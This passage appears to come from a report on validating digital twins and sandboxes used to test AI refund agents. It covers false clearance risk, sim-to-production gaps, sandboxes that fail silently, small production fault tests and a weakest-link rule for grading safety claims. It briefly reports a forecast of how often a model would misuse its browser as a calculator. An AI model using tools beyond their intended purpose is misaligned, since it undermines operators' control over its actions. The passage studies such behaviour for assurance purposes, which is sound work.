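Even within one test, a digital twin can predict some things correctly, such as a device's final state, and get others wrong, such as when the device reaches it. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator's result with what happened when a program switched off a real smart light. In each of five trials that checked the light after a tenth of a second, the simulator reported success, but a camera showed that the light was still on. When the check waited for the light to settle, all 30 trials in that part of the experiment passed.

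They call the relevant measure the false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = probability that the real system fails, given that the simulator passed

The measure was 5 out of 5 for the early check and 0 out of 30 for the late one. It matters because a false alarm wastes engineers' time and a false clearance lets the failure reach customers.

The retailer should therefore write down what the twin is for before checking it. If the purpose is to find out whether a lost confirmation and a late rule can together cause a double refund, the twin has to match the real services' error messages, cache lifetimes and handling of repeated payments.

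The tester runs the agents already in operation through the twin with normal traffic, then compares retries, delays and errors with those recorded in operation. Williams and colleagues used the same idea to explain their worst forecast. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. When they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, they found that most of the error came from differences between the test environment and production. Without those differences, their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

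The tester should also send the twin strange requests. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox that returned wrong results in four ways without reporting an error. For example, when an agent misspelled a field name in a search, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the whole database. Like the mock bugs in ClawsBench, these replies looked legitimate. The researchers found one of the four only by looking for ways in which the sandbox might be protecting the agent, and they had to discard 51 pilot runs.

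The retailer can check the twin against past incidents. If it has records of six disturbances, it can use three to build the twin. It then freezes the twin's settings and checks whether the twin reproduces the other three as they happened. At least one of those three should be a disturbance from which the real system recovered, because a twin that always collapses would pass a test made up only of outages.

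A sandbox result can depend on a setting whose true value is uncertain, so it helps to repeat the analysis with other plausible values. For example, the limit of 150 payments a second may actually be 130 or 170. Suppose the retailer allows two attempts per refund and wants to show that an overload can't sustain itself at 70 new refunds a second. If every attempt times out, the load is 140 requests a second, which supports the conclusion if the limit is 150 but not if it is 130. At 60 refunds a second, the load is at most 120, so the conclusion holds for all three limits.

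Building a second twin is a weak substitute for these checks. Zhan and colleagues tried a second simulator, and it agreed with the first on every case both covered. Only measurements of the real devices revealed the errors the two simulators shared. Two clones built from the same public documentation could easily share errors too.

### Limited faults in production

Some questions can only be answered by causing a real fault in the real system. The retailer should choose faults whose worst outcome it can accept, and should not confirm a result with a fault that could make it pay customers twice.

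The retailer could have employees place 200 small orders and ask for refunds through the normal channel. It would then discard the payment service's confirmations for those orders only and count the agents' refund attempts. Any duplicate payment would go to an employee, who can return it. Somebody should watch the test and be able to stop it at once.

If 60% of the agents make one attempt and 40% make five, as in an earlier example, 200 refunds give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 2.9 for the average number of attempts. The threshold for a self-sustaining overload would lie between 52 and 64 new refunds a second, assuming that agents react to a lost confirmation as they do to an overload. That range is precise enough to check the twin's figure, and the retailer obtains it without causing an overload.

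The tester should write down the twin's prediction before the test, then check whether it was more accurate than a simple guess. Williams and colleagues fixed their main GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the production figures. Across several releases, when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 overall, they were no more accurate than assuming no change. If last month's average predicts agents' retries at least as well as the twin does, the retailer should use the average.

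AWS recommends quarterly "game days" for combinations of failures too dangerous to cause in production. The operations team deliberately causes the failures in a production-like environment and practises its response. These exercises include the human reactions that Liu's sandbox left out, although staff who know the date may react faster than usual.

### The weakest link in a claim about refunds

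Singh and colleagues provide a rule for deciding how much all this evidence supports. They grade each kind of evidence that a claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim's own grade can be no higher than the lowest of these:

L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, and Rel(D) is the set of supports for which the failure of any one would defeat the argument. Each support d has a grade e(d), and unclear evidence counts as absent.

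Consider the claim that "the refund agents will not pay a customer twice in operation when a confirmation is lost and a rule update is late". The retailer might have this evidence:

| Necessary support | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Complete accounts, and the rule version in every policy copy | Strong |
| Fault injection | Both faults confirmed in every run, but in idealised form | Moderate |
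| Timing | Correct cache lifetimes, and update delays from one month of logs | Moderate |
| Transfer to operation | A few retries compared with real ones, with no past incident reproduced | Weak |
| Containment | Nothing to show that the real payment service refuses a repeated reference number | Absent |

The claim's grade is "absent", and another 10,000 runs in the twin would not raise it. The retailer could raise it with less work by sending one employee's refund twice with the same reference number and checking whether the real service pays only once. If it does, and the retailer repeats the test often enough to grade containment as moderate, transfer to operation becomes the weakest support. The next step would be to compare more retries and reproduce a past incident. Meanwhile, the retailer can make a narrower claim, such as "in 300 recorded runs of this twin, no customer received two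 refunds". This claim can earn a strong grade if the records are complete, because it involves no prediction about operation.

The rule has its own weaknesses. It sets a ceiling but does not give a probability of safety. Several moderate supports may also add up to a weaker case than any one of them suggests. The person who decides which supports are necessary may want the claim to pass. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a support because its grade is inconvenient.

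A small change in wording can make a claim depend on additional evidence. If the retailer says that double refunds will happen "less than once in ten years", it also needs to know how often the two faults coincide. Its records provide almost no evidence about that, so the claim would get a low grade even with a perfect twin.
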